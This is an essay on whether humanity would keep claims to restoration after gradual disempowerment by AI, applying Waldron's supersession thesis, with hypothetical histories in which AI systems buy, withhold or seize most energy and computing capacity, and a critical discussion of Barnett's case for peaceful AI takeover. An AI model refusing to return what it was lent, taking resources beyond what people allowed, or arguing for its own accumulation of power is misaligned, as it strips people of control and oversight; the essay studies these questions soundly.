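# Whether humanity's claims to restoration would fade after a gradual disempowerment

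## What could humanity lose step by step, and what would getting it back mean?

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small steps. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) set out the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment* as an alternative to the abrupt AI takeover that most earlier writing on AI risk had described. In their account, companies, governments and ordinary users each hand over a little more work and judgement to AI, usually for sensible reasons, until people no longer control the institutions they live under. This can happen without anyone planning it or any AI system turning on its makers.

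If some of those steps wrong people, they may have a claim to get something back. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued that a right to have something returned can end when circumstances change enough. He was writing about land that settlers took from colonised peoples, and philosophers have debated his argument for decades in connection with Maori and other indigenous land. Nobody seems to have applied it with humanity as the dispossessed party, so applying it to AI means combining two literatures that developed separately.

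### How influence could drain away

Kulveit and colleagues first explain why large institutions serve people as well as they do. People control these institutions explicitly by voting and choosing what to buy. They also have implicit control, which is easier to overlook. Economies and states run on human work and thinking, so whoever is in charge has to keep people able and willing to take part. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and a firm needs staff and customers. Workers can strike, and soldiers can refuse orders. No constitution guarantees this influence, and it lasts only as long as the work requires people.

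In the economy, the process starts with ordinary business decisions. A firm replaces some of its staff with AI because AI is cheaper or better, and competitors that don't do the same lose business. Wages then make up a smaller share of total income. People also lose influence as consumers, since firms produce for whoever has money to spend, and people would account for less and less of the spending. If managers also leave lending, investment and hiring decisions to AI systems, people lose the positions from which they used to direct the economy, along with the salaries.

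A vote has force partly because a government that ignored its citizens would soon run short of revenue, staff and obedience. Citizens lose some of that leverage once a state can tax AI-run businesses instead of wages and use AI in its offices and police. Elections might go on much as before, but a government could ignore the results with less risk to itself. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of a tax on AI use, compares this with rentier states, which live on oil income and so need little work from their citizens. The comparison is helpful, but the paper overstates it by saying that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman, where incomes are fairly high and political rights are few. If anything, this makes the two countries better illustrations, because they show that people can have fairly high incomes and still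 have little political control.

Culture is the least obvious of the three domains. Until recently every story, slogan and custom had to pass through human minds to survive, and customs that ruined the people who kept them tended to die out with those people. Kulveit and colleagues expect this check to weaken as AI systems produce and pass on more of what people read, watch and believe. Ideas could then spread without doing people any good, or because they exploit human weaknesses.

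Losing influence in one domain would matter less if people could use another to recover it. Voters can tax companies, for instance, and customers can boycott them. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that losses in one domain may instead lead to losses in the others. Companies that profit from AI have more to spend on lobbying and advertising, and looser rules let them replace more staff. People who get their news and much of their companionship from AI may see little wrong with the trend. A government that depends on revenue from AI has its own reasons not to intervene. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible.

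Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live tolerably or even very well while their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure their own basic needs. The distinction matters for any later claim to restoration, because people who have lost control but live comfortably have lost something different from people who cannot eat.

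### How much has already changed hands

Some delegation of this kind is under way. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its AI agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). Gallup's running survey of US employees, *Artificial Intelligence*, found that in August 2026, 16 per cent used AI daily in their jobs and 53 per cent used it at least a few times a year. The OpenAI and Gallup figures measure different things, since a person can use AI every day and still make every decision. Together, they suggest that a few workplaces delegate a lot to AI and most delegate little.

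How people lose power may affect their claims to restoration more than how quickly they lose it. *Working with AI* (2026), by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. They described few layoffs but reduced hiring. A dismissed worker can point to the job they lost and the person who ended it, but someone who was never hired usually cannot, and may not even know that the job once existed.

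People can hand over work without losing control. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people who delegate may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the whole arrangement. They reserve the term "permanent disempowerment" for a state in which humanity has lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and has no realistic way of restoring it. By that standard, the figures from 2026 show only delegation.

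Whether disempowerment would ever go that far is disputed. Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) he argues that Kulveit and colleagues depict a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which would be unusual. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters bargained over the use of AI in 2023. Jedlička also thinks countries are more likely to diverge than to be disempowered uniformly across the world. The European Union may cope better than others because of its tradition of market regulation and social security, and the Chinese Communist Party can hold back deployment if it chooses.

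Jedlička's objection casts more doubt on whether the loss of control would be smooth than on whether it would happen. The machine-breakers resisted, but the machines spread anyway, and he grants that the direct effect of such revolts was often short-lived. He also notes that Kulveit and colleagues briefly consider revolt and assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain it. But if he is right about the conflict, that matters considerably for humanity's claims, because a contested loss of control would probably involve broken promises, people shut out of decisions and protests on the record, while a quiet decline by consent might involve none of these.

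### Property, income and control

Three things that people could lose in this way call for different remedies: property, income, and control over collective decisions.

Property here means assets such as land, power stations, data centres and company shares. It has boundaries, and there is usually a record of who held it, so returning it is a definite act that a court can order.

Income is less straightforward. A translator whose clients switch to a machine has lost a livelihood, but nobody is holding wages that belong to the translator, who never had a right to the clients' business. By contrast, an employer who withholds pay for work already done owes a debt and can settle it. Most of the income that AI might displace resembles the translator's. If anything comes back, it will be as new payments, and showing that anyone owes them takes a further argument.

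Control over collective decisions is the power of people, acting together, to set and change the rules they live under, so a claim to regain it is a claim to self-government. One party's share of control shrinks as another's grows, and economic growth cannot make up for the loss. It is also unclear what returning control would involve. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, people might keep their votes throughout but find that the votes had stopped mattering because the state no longer needed the voters. Ballots alone would then not restore control, and people would need a new source of leverage, such as a veto they could enforce or physical command of the power supply.

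The three losses are linked in practice, because whoever owns the energy and the computers earns an income from them and can expect politicians to listen. This report treats the losses separately because a remedy for one may leave the others untouched. A generous pension for every citizen would replace lost income, but it would not give citizens the power to stop a later decision to cut it.

### What giving back would mean

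Restitution is giving back the thing that someone wrongly took or withheld. Compensation is payment or another benefit that a wrongdoer owes for the wrong, whether or not the thing is returned. If a neighbour takes a bicycle and keeps it for a month, returning it is restitution, and paying the owner's bus fares for that month is compensation. The neighbour may well owe both. *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution*, a paper on Waldron's argument, depends on a similar distinction: changed circumstances may end a claim to restitution without necessarily ending a claim to reparation, of which compensation is a common form.

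A claim to restitution also requires an initial injustice, a wrongful taking or withholding from which the claim arises. A bad outcome or later regret is not enough. Someone who sells a house at a fair price and later wants it back has no claim against the buyer, however much its value has risen. The literature on gradual disempowerment contains no ready account of such an injustice. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether institutions will keep responding to human preferences, and they expressly set aside whether those institutions are just. It is therefore a separate question whether a gradual loss that people largely agreed to wrongs anyone.

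A right to recover something is also different from the ability to recover it. When Kulveit and colleagues call the loss effectively irreversible, or Sienicki and Sienicki write of permanence, they mean that people could no longer regain their influence in practice. Waldron's argument is about the right. A robbery victim keeps the right to stolen money after the thief has fled abroad, even though there may be no prospect of getting it back. Someone can also be strong enough to seize a thing after losing title to it. Humanity might likewise lose either the right or the ability to regain its influence while keeping the other.

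### Three histories with one ending

To test these ideas, suppose that the world has 100 units of energy and computing capacity, and that humans hold all of them at the start. Holding a unit means deciding how it is used. By year 40, AI systems hold 95 units and humans hold 5. It does not matter whether the law recognises the AI systems as owners or companies hold the title while AI systems make every decision. The versions of this example differ in how the 95 units changed hands.

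In history A humans sold all 95 units fairly. They understood the terms, they had real alternatives, and they received a proper price.

In history B, humans sold 45 units on the same fair terms and lent the other 50. The loan was due to end in year 20, but the AI systems refused to return the units and are still using them.

In history C, the AI systems took all 95 units without buying or borrowing them. They did so under rules that gave people no say, such as rules that let only AI-run operators bid for power and sites.

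| History | How AI systems came to hold 95 units | Initial injustice | What restitution would return, at first sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Humans sold 95 fairly | None | Nothing |
| B | Humans sold 45 fairly and lent 50 | The refusal in year 20 | 50 units |
| C | AI systems took 95 under rules that excluded people | The exclusion and the taking | 95 units and a say over the rules |

An observer who arrived in year 40 and counted units could not tell the three histories apart. Comparing living standards would not help either. If each unit yielded thirty times as much in year 40 as at the start, the 5 units in human hands would yield 50% more than all 100 did originally. In all three histories, people would be richer than before while controlling a twentieth of the capacity. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, and it can happen whether or not anyone is wronged.

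In history A, people may regret what they did, and their descendants may regret it more, but the sales give them no claim to restitution. They could still have a different claim on the AI systems' wealth, based on need or on fair shares. That claim would depend only on how things stand in year 40.

In History B, the clear injustice is the refusal to return the 50 borrowed units in year 20. Lending them was not unjust, and the AI systems' use of them for the first twenty years was part of the bargain. Full restitution would leave humans with 55 units and the AI systems with the 45 that they bought. Humans would get back the same amount of capacity rather than the original machines, since chips from year 0 would be scrap by year 40. A borrower of grain likewise repays the same quantity. Humans would also be due compensation for going without 50 units for twenty years, because returning the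 units in year 40 would not make up for those 1,000 unit-years of lost use.

The AI systems' refusal to return the units also suggests that, by year 20, people had already lost much of their control over the courts, or over whoever was supposed to carry out the courts' orders, because a working court would have enforced the loan.

History C involves the largest taking and the most awkward remedy. Returning the 95 units would restore the property, but if the rules that excluded people stayed in force, the AI systems could take the units again the next year. People would therefore need a say over the rules as well. The amount owed is also hard to determine, because if people had been able to vote and bargain from the beginning, they might have chosen to sell some of the units, perhaps as many as in history A, and nobody in year 40 can know how many. The exclusion is easier to establish, because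 it doesn't depend on guessing what people would have done with a say they never had.

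## How can changed circumstances end a right to have something returned?

In history B the AI systems owed humans 50 units in year 20. They may not still owe them in year 40, because changes in the intervening years may affect who ought to hold the units. Waldron's *Historic Injustice* (1992), a chapter in a book on ethics in New Zealand, and a closely similar article of the same year deal with such changes. The supersession thesis is the claim that the situation resulting from an unjust act can become just if circumstances change enough. This change from unjust to just is called supersession.

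Under the supersession thesis, the original act remains as wrong as it was, but the moral standing of the situation it produced, in which one group holds the land and another goes without, may change. In *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis*, Waldron (2004) considers a wrong that leaves a people deprived, in 1860, of resources to which they are entitled. If the deprivation lasts while conditions change drastically, the descendants may then have everything they are entitled to, judged by the needs and claims of people now alive. Or they may still have too little, in which case, he says, one can explain and correct that injustice without mentioning 1860. Supersession therefore ends a claim to get the old thing back, but doesn't settle whether the present division is fair.

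### The land in New Zealand

Maori chiefs and the British Crown signed the Treaty of Waitangi in 1840. According to Waldron, the chiefs ceded sovereignty and gave the Crown the first right to buy their land, and the Crown promised to protect their property, authority and way of life. The book containing his 1992 chapter treats whether they ceded sovereignty as an open question. The Waitangi Tribunal, which the New Zealand government set up in 1975 to hear Maori grievances, found that the Crown had acted unconscionably when it bought most of the South Island from the Ngai Tahu tribe. The Crown paid a little over £14,750 for 34 million acres and left the tribe 35,000 acres, roughly a thousandth of that area.

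Waldron accepts that the settlement of New Zealand involved serious injustice, but he disputes a remedy that some claimants seek, which he calls reversion. Under reversion, titles and powers of government would go back to the people who held them before the wrong, and they would set the terms on which everyone else used the land. This assumes that whoever had the right to the land in 1850 would still have it in 2003 if not for the injustice. But the population is now about twenty times what it was in 1840, and there has been a great deal of intermarriage. Farming, mining and roads have transformed what the land can yield, and most New Zealanders, including Maori, live in cities. Waldron finds it incredible that justice should require the same things there now as it did at first contact. He still thinks that apologies are in order and that the descendants of those wronged may have a claim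 to at least symbolic compensation.

He says that his forebears came from England and Ireland four generations ago, and that his great-grandfather worked as a labourer on the big sheep farms whose titles the Tribunal's findings put in doubt. He is sure that this background has affected his views, which include a general scepticism about claims based on who was there first. His admission is a good reason to test the argument on an example that doesn't involve New Zealanders, though it doesn't count against the argument itself.

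The American philosopher David Lyons had made a similar argument fifteen years earlier, in a 1977 work that Meyer and Waligore list as a forerunner in their introduction to a collection of essays on supersession. Lyons asked whether Native Americans still held their original rights to land that Europeans had taken illicitly. He was criticizing Robert Nozick's theory of property, in which a holding is just if it came about by a series of just steps. Lyons thought that Nozick exaggerated how well such rights survive a change of circumstances. If castaways have divided an island among themselves and more castaways arrive, the first group may have to make room, and perhaps pool what it holds. Lyons concluded that Native Americans have a valid claim to a fair share of present resources and opportunities, but he doubted that they have a special claim based on their ancestors' occupation.

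### Waterholes in a drought

Waldron gives the example of a large plain where several groups live, each with its own waterhole, and everyone knows there are enough for all of them. Groups G and F use different waterholes in the east of the plain. While water is plentiful, G may keep F away from G's waterhole, since F can drink at its own.

Then one year every waterhole in the east dries up except G's. G acquired its waterhole fairly, but it is no longer entitled to turn F away. Nor can G keep using the water freely as its own, and it might have to agree to rationing for everyone in the east. This version of the story, in which nobody has wronged anybody, is meant to show that a change in the weather can reduce the rights of even a legitimate owner.

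In another version of the case, F comes to G's waterhole out of greed while water is still plentiful. It uses violence to make G share, and does not let G drink at F's waterhole in return. This is plainly unjust, and G would be right to drive F out the next day if it could. But then the same drought comes, and F's own waterhole dries up with the others. If F had stayed at home, it would now have a right to come and share G's water. Waldron concludes that F's use of the water has stopped being an injustice and is now part of what justice requires. Ordering F to leave would have little point, since G would have to let it back in the next morning.

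In a harder version of the case, F depends on G's water because of its own invasion as well as the weather. F invades and settles beside G's waterhole. If it had stayed near its old home, it could have moved to waterholes in the west when its own failed, but those are too far to reach from G's waterhole. Waldron thinks that G must still share, at least until F can practicably move elsewhere.

Many people will feel that F has forfeited any such claim by its conduct. He concedes this for the sake of argument and turns to the invaders' infant children, many of whom would die on a trek to the west. These children are there because of the invasion but took no part in it. He infers that the circumstances that supersede an injustice can include direct results of the injustice, which people call "facts on the ground" in territorial disputes.

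Most real disputes resemble this harder version, because colonists usually arrive before any drought or similar emergency, and their settlement produces the population that later needs the land. But the example shows only that the children have a claim not to die of thirst. It doesn't follow that their parents may drink as much as G's people do, or that the family may stay once someone offers to carry the children west. If F has the animals and water skins to move the children itself, it ought to do so before it draws on G's supply, since the group that created the danger should bear the burden of ending it where it can.

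*Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution* retells the story with higher stakes, using space travellers who crash on a small planet. When one group's resources disappear, two groups have to live off a single bundle of resources, which supports them only at subsistence level. Handing anything back would threaten the lives of people who, generations after the taking, are innocent of it. It is easy to agree that nobody should hand anything back in that case, but the agreement clearly depends a great deal on how scarce the resources are.

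### Ways to resist the inference

Waldron also states the argument in general terms. Circumstances affect what counts as a just acquisition. For example, claiming a waterhole for exclusive use is fair when there are plenty and unfair when there is only one. Circumstances must therefore affect what counts as an unjust intrusion, because an intrusion is unjust only if the holder had a right to keep the intruder out. And if that right can lapse, someone who is already inside may no longer be there unjustly. He thinks denying this possibility would make historical entitlement completely insensitive to circumstances.

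A strict believer in historical title could accept this result and hold that G's ownership of the waterhole continues through the drought, and that F's thirst gives G a reason to be kind but no duty. Hardly anyone goes that far. Even Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), denied that the owner of the last working waterhole in a desert may charge whatever he likes. A theory of property that makes this exception accepts that circumstances matter, and the remaining dispute is about how bad they have to be.

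A more promising argument is that a drought affects use but not ownership. A hiker in a blizzard may break into a locked cabin and burn the firewood, but the cabin still belongs to its owner. The hiker has to leave when the weather clears and should probably pay for the wood. On this view, F may drink during the drought, but G's title remains and regains its full force when the rain returns. Waldron rejects this argument. He insists that supersession concerns the injustice itself and not only the choice of remedy, and he objects to holding property rights constant while circumstances change. He treats compensation for the original invasion as a separate matter.

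But in his own harder case, G has to share only until F can move, which sounds much more like the cabin case than a change of ownership. The waterhole example alone doesn't show which description is right. A drought usually ends, and later writers use "dormant" for supersession that would end with it. New Zealand's twentyfold population growth will not reverse in the same way, and an owner who can never again exclude anyone has lost most of what ownership involves.

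Another objection accepts that innocent newcomers may share but denies this to thieves, on the principle that people should not profit from their own wrongs. Waldron answers that this depends on the principle of justice at issue. If a principle gives everyone in a certain condition a right to something, it doesn't matter how a person came to be in that condition, unless the principle contains an exception for people who got there by wrongdoing. Anyone who wants such an exception has to argue for it. This seems fair, but anyone who rejects the exception has to argue for that too. An exception for thieves looks cruel if the principle is that thirsty people may drink, and an exception for their children looks indefensible. But excluding thieves looks quite reasonable if the principle is that people may keep what they have built their lives around.

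The waterhole example also differs from the South Island case, because F shares G's water, whereas the Crown took nearly everything. Suppose F had driven G away and kept the whole waterhole. The drought would then entitle F only to a share, and G could demand to be let back in because of its own thirst, without mentioning the invasion. At most, the example shows that a claim to what was taken can be replaced by a claim to a fair share of what there is. For a people left with a thousandth of its land, a fair share could be a large improvement.

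The political philosopher Paul Patton takes a similarly modest view of the result. In *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession*, he argues that Waldron shows only that unjust distributions of property may become just in certain limited circumstances, and he finds it unclear whether the colonisation of Australia meets those conditions. The inference supports little more than that. Waldron himself wavers between saying early in the 2004 paper that nobody can plausibly deny the possibility of supersession and saying by the end that he is "far from adamant" that the analysis behind it is correct.

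### Why time alone changes nothing

Waldron denies that his thesis makes a settlement legitimate just because it has lasted a certain number of years. He knows of no argument based on the passage of time itself, although he grants that the doctrine of adverse possession comes close. Under this legal rule, someone who openly occupies another person's land for long enough can become its owner. But even here, the usual justifications are based on changes that tend to come with time: evidence about the original title becomes harder to find, occupants come to rely on staying, and an owner who never objected starts to look like someone who didn't mind.

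The number of years is therefore a poor guide to whether a right to return has ended. In the waterhole story, the drought supersedes the injustice of F's intrusion in a single season. If the rain had kept falling and nothing else had changed, the intrusion would have been as unjust after two centuries as on the first day. In New Zealand the decisive change was population growth, which took generations, so it is easy to mistake its effect for the effect of time.

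Changes can also make an injustice worse. Suppose that F's own waterhole stays full while G's people double in number. Every litre that F takes now harms G more than it did at the start, and G may even have a claim on F's water. Waldron allows for this, saying that events may supersede an injustice, intensify it or leave it as it was. In a 1992 passage that Christie quotes in *The supersession of Indigenous understandings of justice and morals*, he wrote that from the possibility of supersession "it does not follow that it always happens". He added that everything depends on which circumstances are morally significant and how they have changed.

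A large part of the dispute is over which circumstances are morally significant. Gordon Christie, an indigenous legal scholar in Vancouver, objects that writers on supersession settle this entirely within their own tradition, which treats individual choice and individual flourishing as basic. Many indigenous societies start instead from mutual responsibilities that tie people to one another and to the natural world, and they may have quite different ideas about how a people's connection to land can change. Christie declines to argue with the thesis on its merits because he thinks that would mean accepting its terms, so he hasn't refuted it. But he does make clear that somebody has to decide which changes are relevant. In Canada, on his account, the courts and scholars of the settler society have decided this without asking the people whose land was at stake.

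In 2004, Waldron discussed population and need, attachment and expectation, and the balance of forces as circumstances whose change might end such a right. He did not claim that this list was complete, saying that one can only name the likely candidates.

### Population and need

Both at the waterholes and in New Zealand, the key change is that many people now have to live off the resources around them because they have no practicable alternative. Their numbers alone would not be enough if they could reasonably leave. There may have been a time when the settlers in New Zealand could reasonably have gone back to Britain, as the colonists of some failed settlements did. Waldron thinks that time has long passed, because millions of people of non-Maori descent have nowhere to go as a group and Britain has made it clear that it would not take them.

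He applies the condition to the Israeli settlements in the territories that Israel occupied in 1967, whose establishment he regards as undeniably unjust. He finds that they don't meet it, because every settlement lies within a day's walk of a state that would take the settlers back. He adds that many of the settlers hope to widen their options, whereas the thesis was meant for people whose options have shrunk. He reaches a different conclusion about the foundation of Israel in 1948. Whatever injustice it involved, later generations of Jewish inhabitants have no other home to return to, so he thinks their living there cannot now be unjust. He leaves open whether Palestinian refugees still have a right to return, since it isn't obvious that one group's staying rules out the other's coming back. So even where the condition protects people's presence, it doesn't automatically defeat every claim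 against them.

Waldron's argument has a consequence that he calls distressing. If one population drives another out by force and there is no real prospect of return, the demographic facts have changed, and what justice requires has to reflect that change. He wants the people responsible tried and punished, but a trial would not revive the old entitlement. Critics object that this rewards wrongdoers who hold on for long enough.

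The argument from need reflects a wider attitude he takes from Kant, that people who unavoidably live side by side should share what surrounds them fairly, as though they were a new community, even if an injustice brought some of them there. A reader can accept the waterhole argument without this attitude. Someone who gives history far more weight than he does, and thinks old titles should normally prevail, can still agree that a thirsty child's need for water overrides an old title.

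### Plans and attachments

Waldron has another argument that would work even if nothing ever became scarce. According to the abstract of a reply by the legal scholar Douglas Sanderson, posted on the blog Turtle Talk as *Douglas Sanderson's "Against Supercession"* (2011), Waldron argues that entitlements fade over time. Sanderson lists this separately from Waldron's point that we can't know what would have happened without the injustice, which is the difficulty that came up in history C.

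The fading argument starts from one answer to why people have a right to keep what they have acquired, which is that they build their lives around it. In words that Christie quotes from the 1992 article, a possession becomes "in effect a part of her life" and has a role in what its owner will do later as well as now. Taking it is wrong because it wrecks her plans. But if the right rests on those plans, it should weaken when they change. For some years after a farmer loses a field, her life may still revolve around it. Decades later, she has put her efforts and feelings into another way of making a living. By then, Waldron argues, it is hard to believe that the field is still the centre of her economic life. She may yearn for it or spend her days campaigning to get it back, but he does not count this as living with the field and using it.

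Meanwhile, the taker's attachment grows. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, observed that custom makes people fond of what they have long enjoyed, so that they prefer it to more valuable things they know less well and easily do without what they have never had. Waldron thinks this attachment matters morally. John Locke had held that people gain a claim to land by putting their labour, and so something of themselves, into it. If that is any part of why first occupants have rights, then someone who puts a working life into stolen land has also put something into it, and this must carry some weight. Waldron thinks the taker's growing attachment, together with the declining attachment on the other side, may supersede the original wrong.

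The law can speed this up. Waldron, following Jeremy Bentham, argues that people's expectations about property depend mostly on what the law lets them keep. A government that wrongly protects unjust holdings encourages the holders to plan around them, and it may later be wrong to upset those plans.

This argument is weaker than the one from need. Thirst gives F's children a claim whatever their parents did, but it seems reasonable to make an exception for wrongdoers when the claim rests on attachment to stolen goods. The farmer's plans no longer include the field because the taker has kept her out of it, and it would be perverse to count that against her. The argument would also put people who recover at a disadvantage, since a farmer who refused to rebuild her life would keep a stronger claim than a neighbour in the same position who rebuilt hers.

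Waldron sees part of the problem. He contends that Palestinian leaders have kept the refugees' attachment alive partly by making it hard for the refugees to settle elsewhere, and he thinks that deliberately maintaining an attachment doesn't make it less significant. He also admits that his conclusion may seem harsh, and defends it by saying that nobody can pretend a long-lost resource still plays a part in its owner's life when it doesn't. That is true, but it only answers people who agree that the right depended on the part the resource played.

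Many rights do not depend on the holder's use of a thing or plans for it. A lender can demand repayment of money she had forgotten and had no plans for, because the borrower promised to repay it. An heir can claim a house he has never seen. A people whose bond with its land consists largely of responsibilities, as Christie describes, does not obviously lose those responsibilities when outsiders prevent it from carrying them out. Fading therefore threatens rights based on use and plans much more than rights based on a promise, and the 50 borrowed units in history B are owed because of a promise.

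### The balance of forces

Waldron's remaining kind of change also comes from Hume, who thought property originates in a truce. People seize what they can and fight over it. If possession happens to settle into a stable pattern, everyone can gain by letting others keep what they hold, because there will be less fighting and more trade. The resulting convention turns mere holdings into property. Before that convention exists, Hume thought, there is no property, so nobody can take it unjustly.

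Waldron gets something like supersession out of this by imagining a territory with a settled convention about who owns what. A war destroys the power that upheld it. Settlers then seize land, which is unjust by the old convention, in the hope of influencing the next one. Years later a new convention takes hold and probably ratifies some of their holdings. He grants that the pure Humean story falls slightly outside his thesis, since it includes no initial injustice. It also differs from his other two kinds of change because the principles change along with the circumstances. He also points out that it gives the settlers no ground for complaint when others attack them. If the argument gives no basis for objecting to how people gain possession, it gives none for objecting to how others try to dislodge them.

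He defends the thesis as a whole against the charge that it amounts to giving in to force. At the waterhole, he says, what is just depends on the fact that people are thirsty and water is nearby, and the violence that brought them there is irrelevant. This is a good defence of the argument from need, but it doesn't help much here, because in a Humean convention a group's share depends on how much trouble the group could cause.

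Hume wrote in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751) that if humans lived among rational creatures far too weak to resist them, the laws of humanity would require humans to treat those creatures gently, but justice would not, strictly speaking, apply to the creatures, and they could own nothing. By that reasoning, a people that had lost all its power would have no claims of justice left to supersede. Under the argument from need, however, the same people's helplessness could entitle them to a share.

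## If power passed gradually and by agreement, was anyone wronged?

Waldron's cases of supersession all begin with a wrong, such as F forcing its way to G's waterhole or the Crown buying most of the South Island for almost nothing. The question of whether changed circumstances have ended the injustice arises only afterwards. If humanity lost its influence without anyone being wronged, it would have no claim to restitution for later changes to weaken. History A describes such a loss. Some people who work on AI expect something like it, and at least one has argued at length that it would be acceptable.

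### Barnett's case for a peaceful transfer

Matthew Barnett is a co-founder of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, Barnett (2025) distinguishes violent disempowerment, in which AI systems take power by force, from peaceful disempowerment, in which humans lose most of their relative wealth, prestige and authority through lawful trade and cooperation. He doesn't count disempowerment as peaceful if AI systems steal people's wealth, strip them of all their rights or make the planet too hot to live on. He thinks peaceful disempowerment is probably good, or at least neutral.

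Barnett compares humanity to the landed aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, a small class of landowners held most of the capital and dominated politics in almost every society. A century or two later, their economic and political influence was minor at best. Yet many aristocrats prospered by investing in industry, and others did well enough without investing, because most of the new wealth didn't come at their expense. Barnett borrowed the comparison from the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who had used it to warn that owning capital would not protect people from losing power.

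Barnett also argues that the material a mind is made of should make no moral difference. People let children grow up, acquire legal freedoms and become powerful, and he would treat AI systems with sufficiently sophisticated minds the same way. In an exchange with a critic, he imagined robots that are made of silicon but behave exactly like humans and feel happiness and pain as they do. If such robots lawfully came to own most of the world, he would see no reason to object. Anyone who worries about a peaceful AI takeover should therefore be able to name a relevant difference between these robots and real AI systems.

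One commenter on *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* pointed out that AI systems, unlike children, may have no conscious experience, so their preferences might not matter in themselves. Barnett is inclined to think they matter anyway. Another commenter noted that developers shape what AI systems want, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models, would sign away any legal rights it had if Anthropic asked nicely. The comparison with children looks weak here, because parents can influence their children's wishes but can't choose them, and a parent who could would be keeping power rather than passing it on. Likewise, if a company can design the preferences of AI systems, selling to those systems may amount to selling to the company.

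The aristocracy comparison has problems too. A commenter pointed out that the aristocrats' share fell because other people earned wages. The commenter doubted that AI systems could earn much, since anyone could copy a willing AI worker and drive wages down to subsistence. Barnett replied that freed slaves also began with almost nothing and gained some independence through paid work, and that AI wages might stay above subsistence until AI workers saturated the market. AI systems would need good wages for a long time to buy 95 per cent of the world's energy and computing capacity. If the commenter is right, AI systems that hold that much probably didn't buy it with their wages.

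AI systems could, however, come to own most capital by investing. Another of Barnett's readers asked whether superintelligent systems would manage capital better than humans and so eventually own all of it. Suppose AI systems start with 5 per cent of the world's capital, their holdings grow by 20 per cent a year, and human holdings grow by 5 per cent a year. After about 44 years AI systems would own 95 per cent, although no human had sold anything and human wealth had grown more than eightfold. It is hard to find a wrong in this example, and it supports Barnett better than the example of the aristocrats does.

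The aristocrats lost a power over other people that few would now say they had a right to. A duke still had a vote after his country adopted universal suffrage, whereas people who went through gradual disempowerment could end up with much less than an equal say. Barnett could answer that AI systems deserve a say too, and that equal shares will be small if there are billions of them. But the human share would then depend on how many copies somebody chose to make, and a division is hardly fair if one party can enlarge its share by copying itself. The old rulers also didn't always give up power willingly. Louis XVI defied his Assembly and was executed, and monarchs who later gave up their powers peacefully knew what had happened to him.

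Barnett describes peaceful disempowerment as people willingly transferring power. But when a critic raised broad public consent to the risks of AI, he replied that consent makes sense for individuals and becomes less coherent for a whole society. He said that no society agreed to agriculture or the Industrial Revolution, and that he would rather weigh costs and benefits. His answer means that "willingly" can describe only the individual bargains. He still needs a reason to think that many fair bargains between individuals add up to a fair loss of control by everyone.

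### Nozick's test for a fair sale

Nozick's theory of property offers such a reason. According to MIT OpenCourseWare course notes, the theory holds that any distribution is just if it came about through just original acquisition and a series of just transfers, and that a transfer is just only if the parties agree to it voluntarily and without fraud or theft. In his best-known example, a million people each pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up with $250,000, far more than anyone else has. Nozick argues that the result is just because the spectators had a right to their money and chose to spend it this way. He adds that people who stayed at home can't complain, because they still have everything they had before.

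By this principle, history A contains no injustice, because humans knowingly sold their 95 units for a proper price. The size of their remaining share does not affect that judgment.

Scholars disagree about whether AI systems should be able to buy things at all. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in the *Virginia Law Review* for giving them the right to make contracts, hold property and bring tort claims, because a long series of small, mutually beneficial deals would give humans and AI systems a reason to keep the peace. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson opposes legal personhood for any artefact. In *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy* (2026), she argues that nobody can build an artefact that is a human's peer, especially one that people can manufacture and replicate quickly. If her view becomes law, the buyers in history A are companies. The sales might still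 be fair, but sellers who believed that people ran those companies could say they had misunderstood the deal.

In *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) also put a limit on fair sales. Locke had held that people may take things from the common stock if they leave enough and as good for others. Nozick keeps a weaker condition, that taking something doesn't create permanent ownership if it leaves people who can no longer use it worse off. The condition also applies to later sales. Since nobody may appropriate all the drinkable water in the world, nobody may buy it all up either. He imagines a buyer who makes secret bids to all the owners at once, so that each sells believing he can easily buy more from the others. Together these purchases break the condition, even though no single one does.

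A reader put a similar case to Barnett, in which AI systems lawfully buy farmland and use it for other purposes until many people can't provide for themselves. Barnett agreed that it would be bad if many people became destitute and died, but he thinks this unlikely because automation would create so much wealth that welfare, charity, dividends and the sale of assets could support everyone. Nozick thought his own condition would almost never take effect, since the price of a scarce thing rises as a buyer acquires more of it. Rising prices stop a buyer only if it runs short of money, and AI systems whose capital grew by 20 per cent a year might not.

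Even so, history A passes Nozick's test. His baseline is so far below what a private-property economy can produce that he expects only a catastrophe to push people below it. *Locke + Nozick = Locke* (2016), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, objects that the right comparison is with the status quo. But people in history A are better off by that standard too if growth has made their 5 units more productive than all 100 once were. They are worse off only than in a world where they kept all 100 units and enjoyed the same growth, which would leave them with twenty times as much. They probably couldn't have achieved that growth without the AI systems, and the comparison leaves out whatever they bought with the proceeds of the sales.

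All of these comparisons are about output. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, a critic of Nozick, imagined two people who farm land in common until one of them takes all of it and hires the other. The hired farmer earns more than she used to grow, so she is no worse off by Nozick's standard, but she now works under the owner's direction. People in history A could end up in her position.

### What the sellers could agree to

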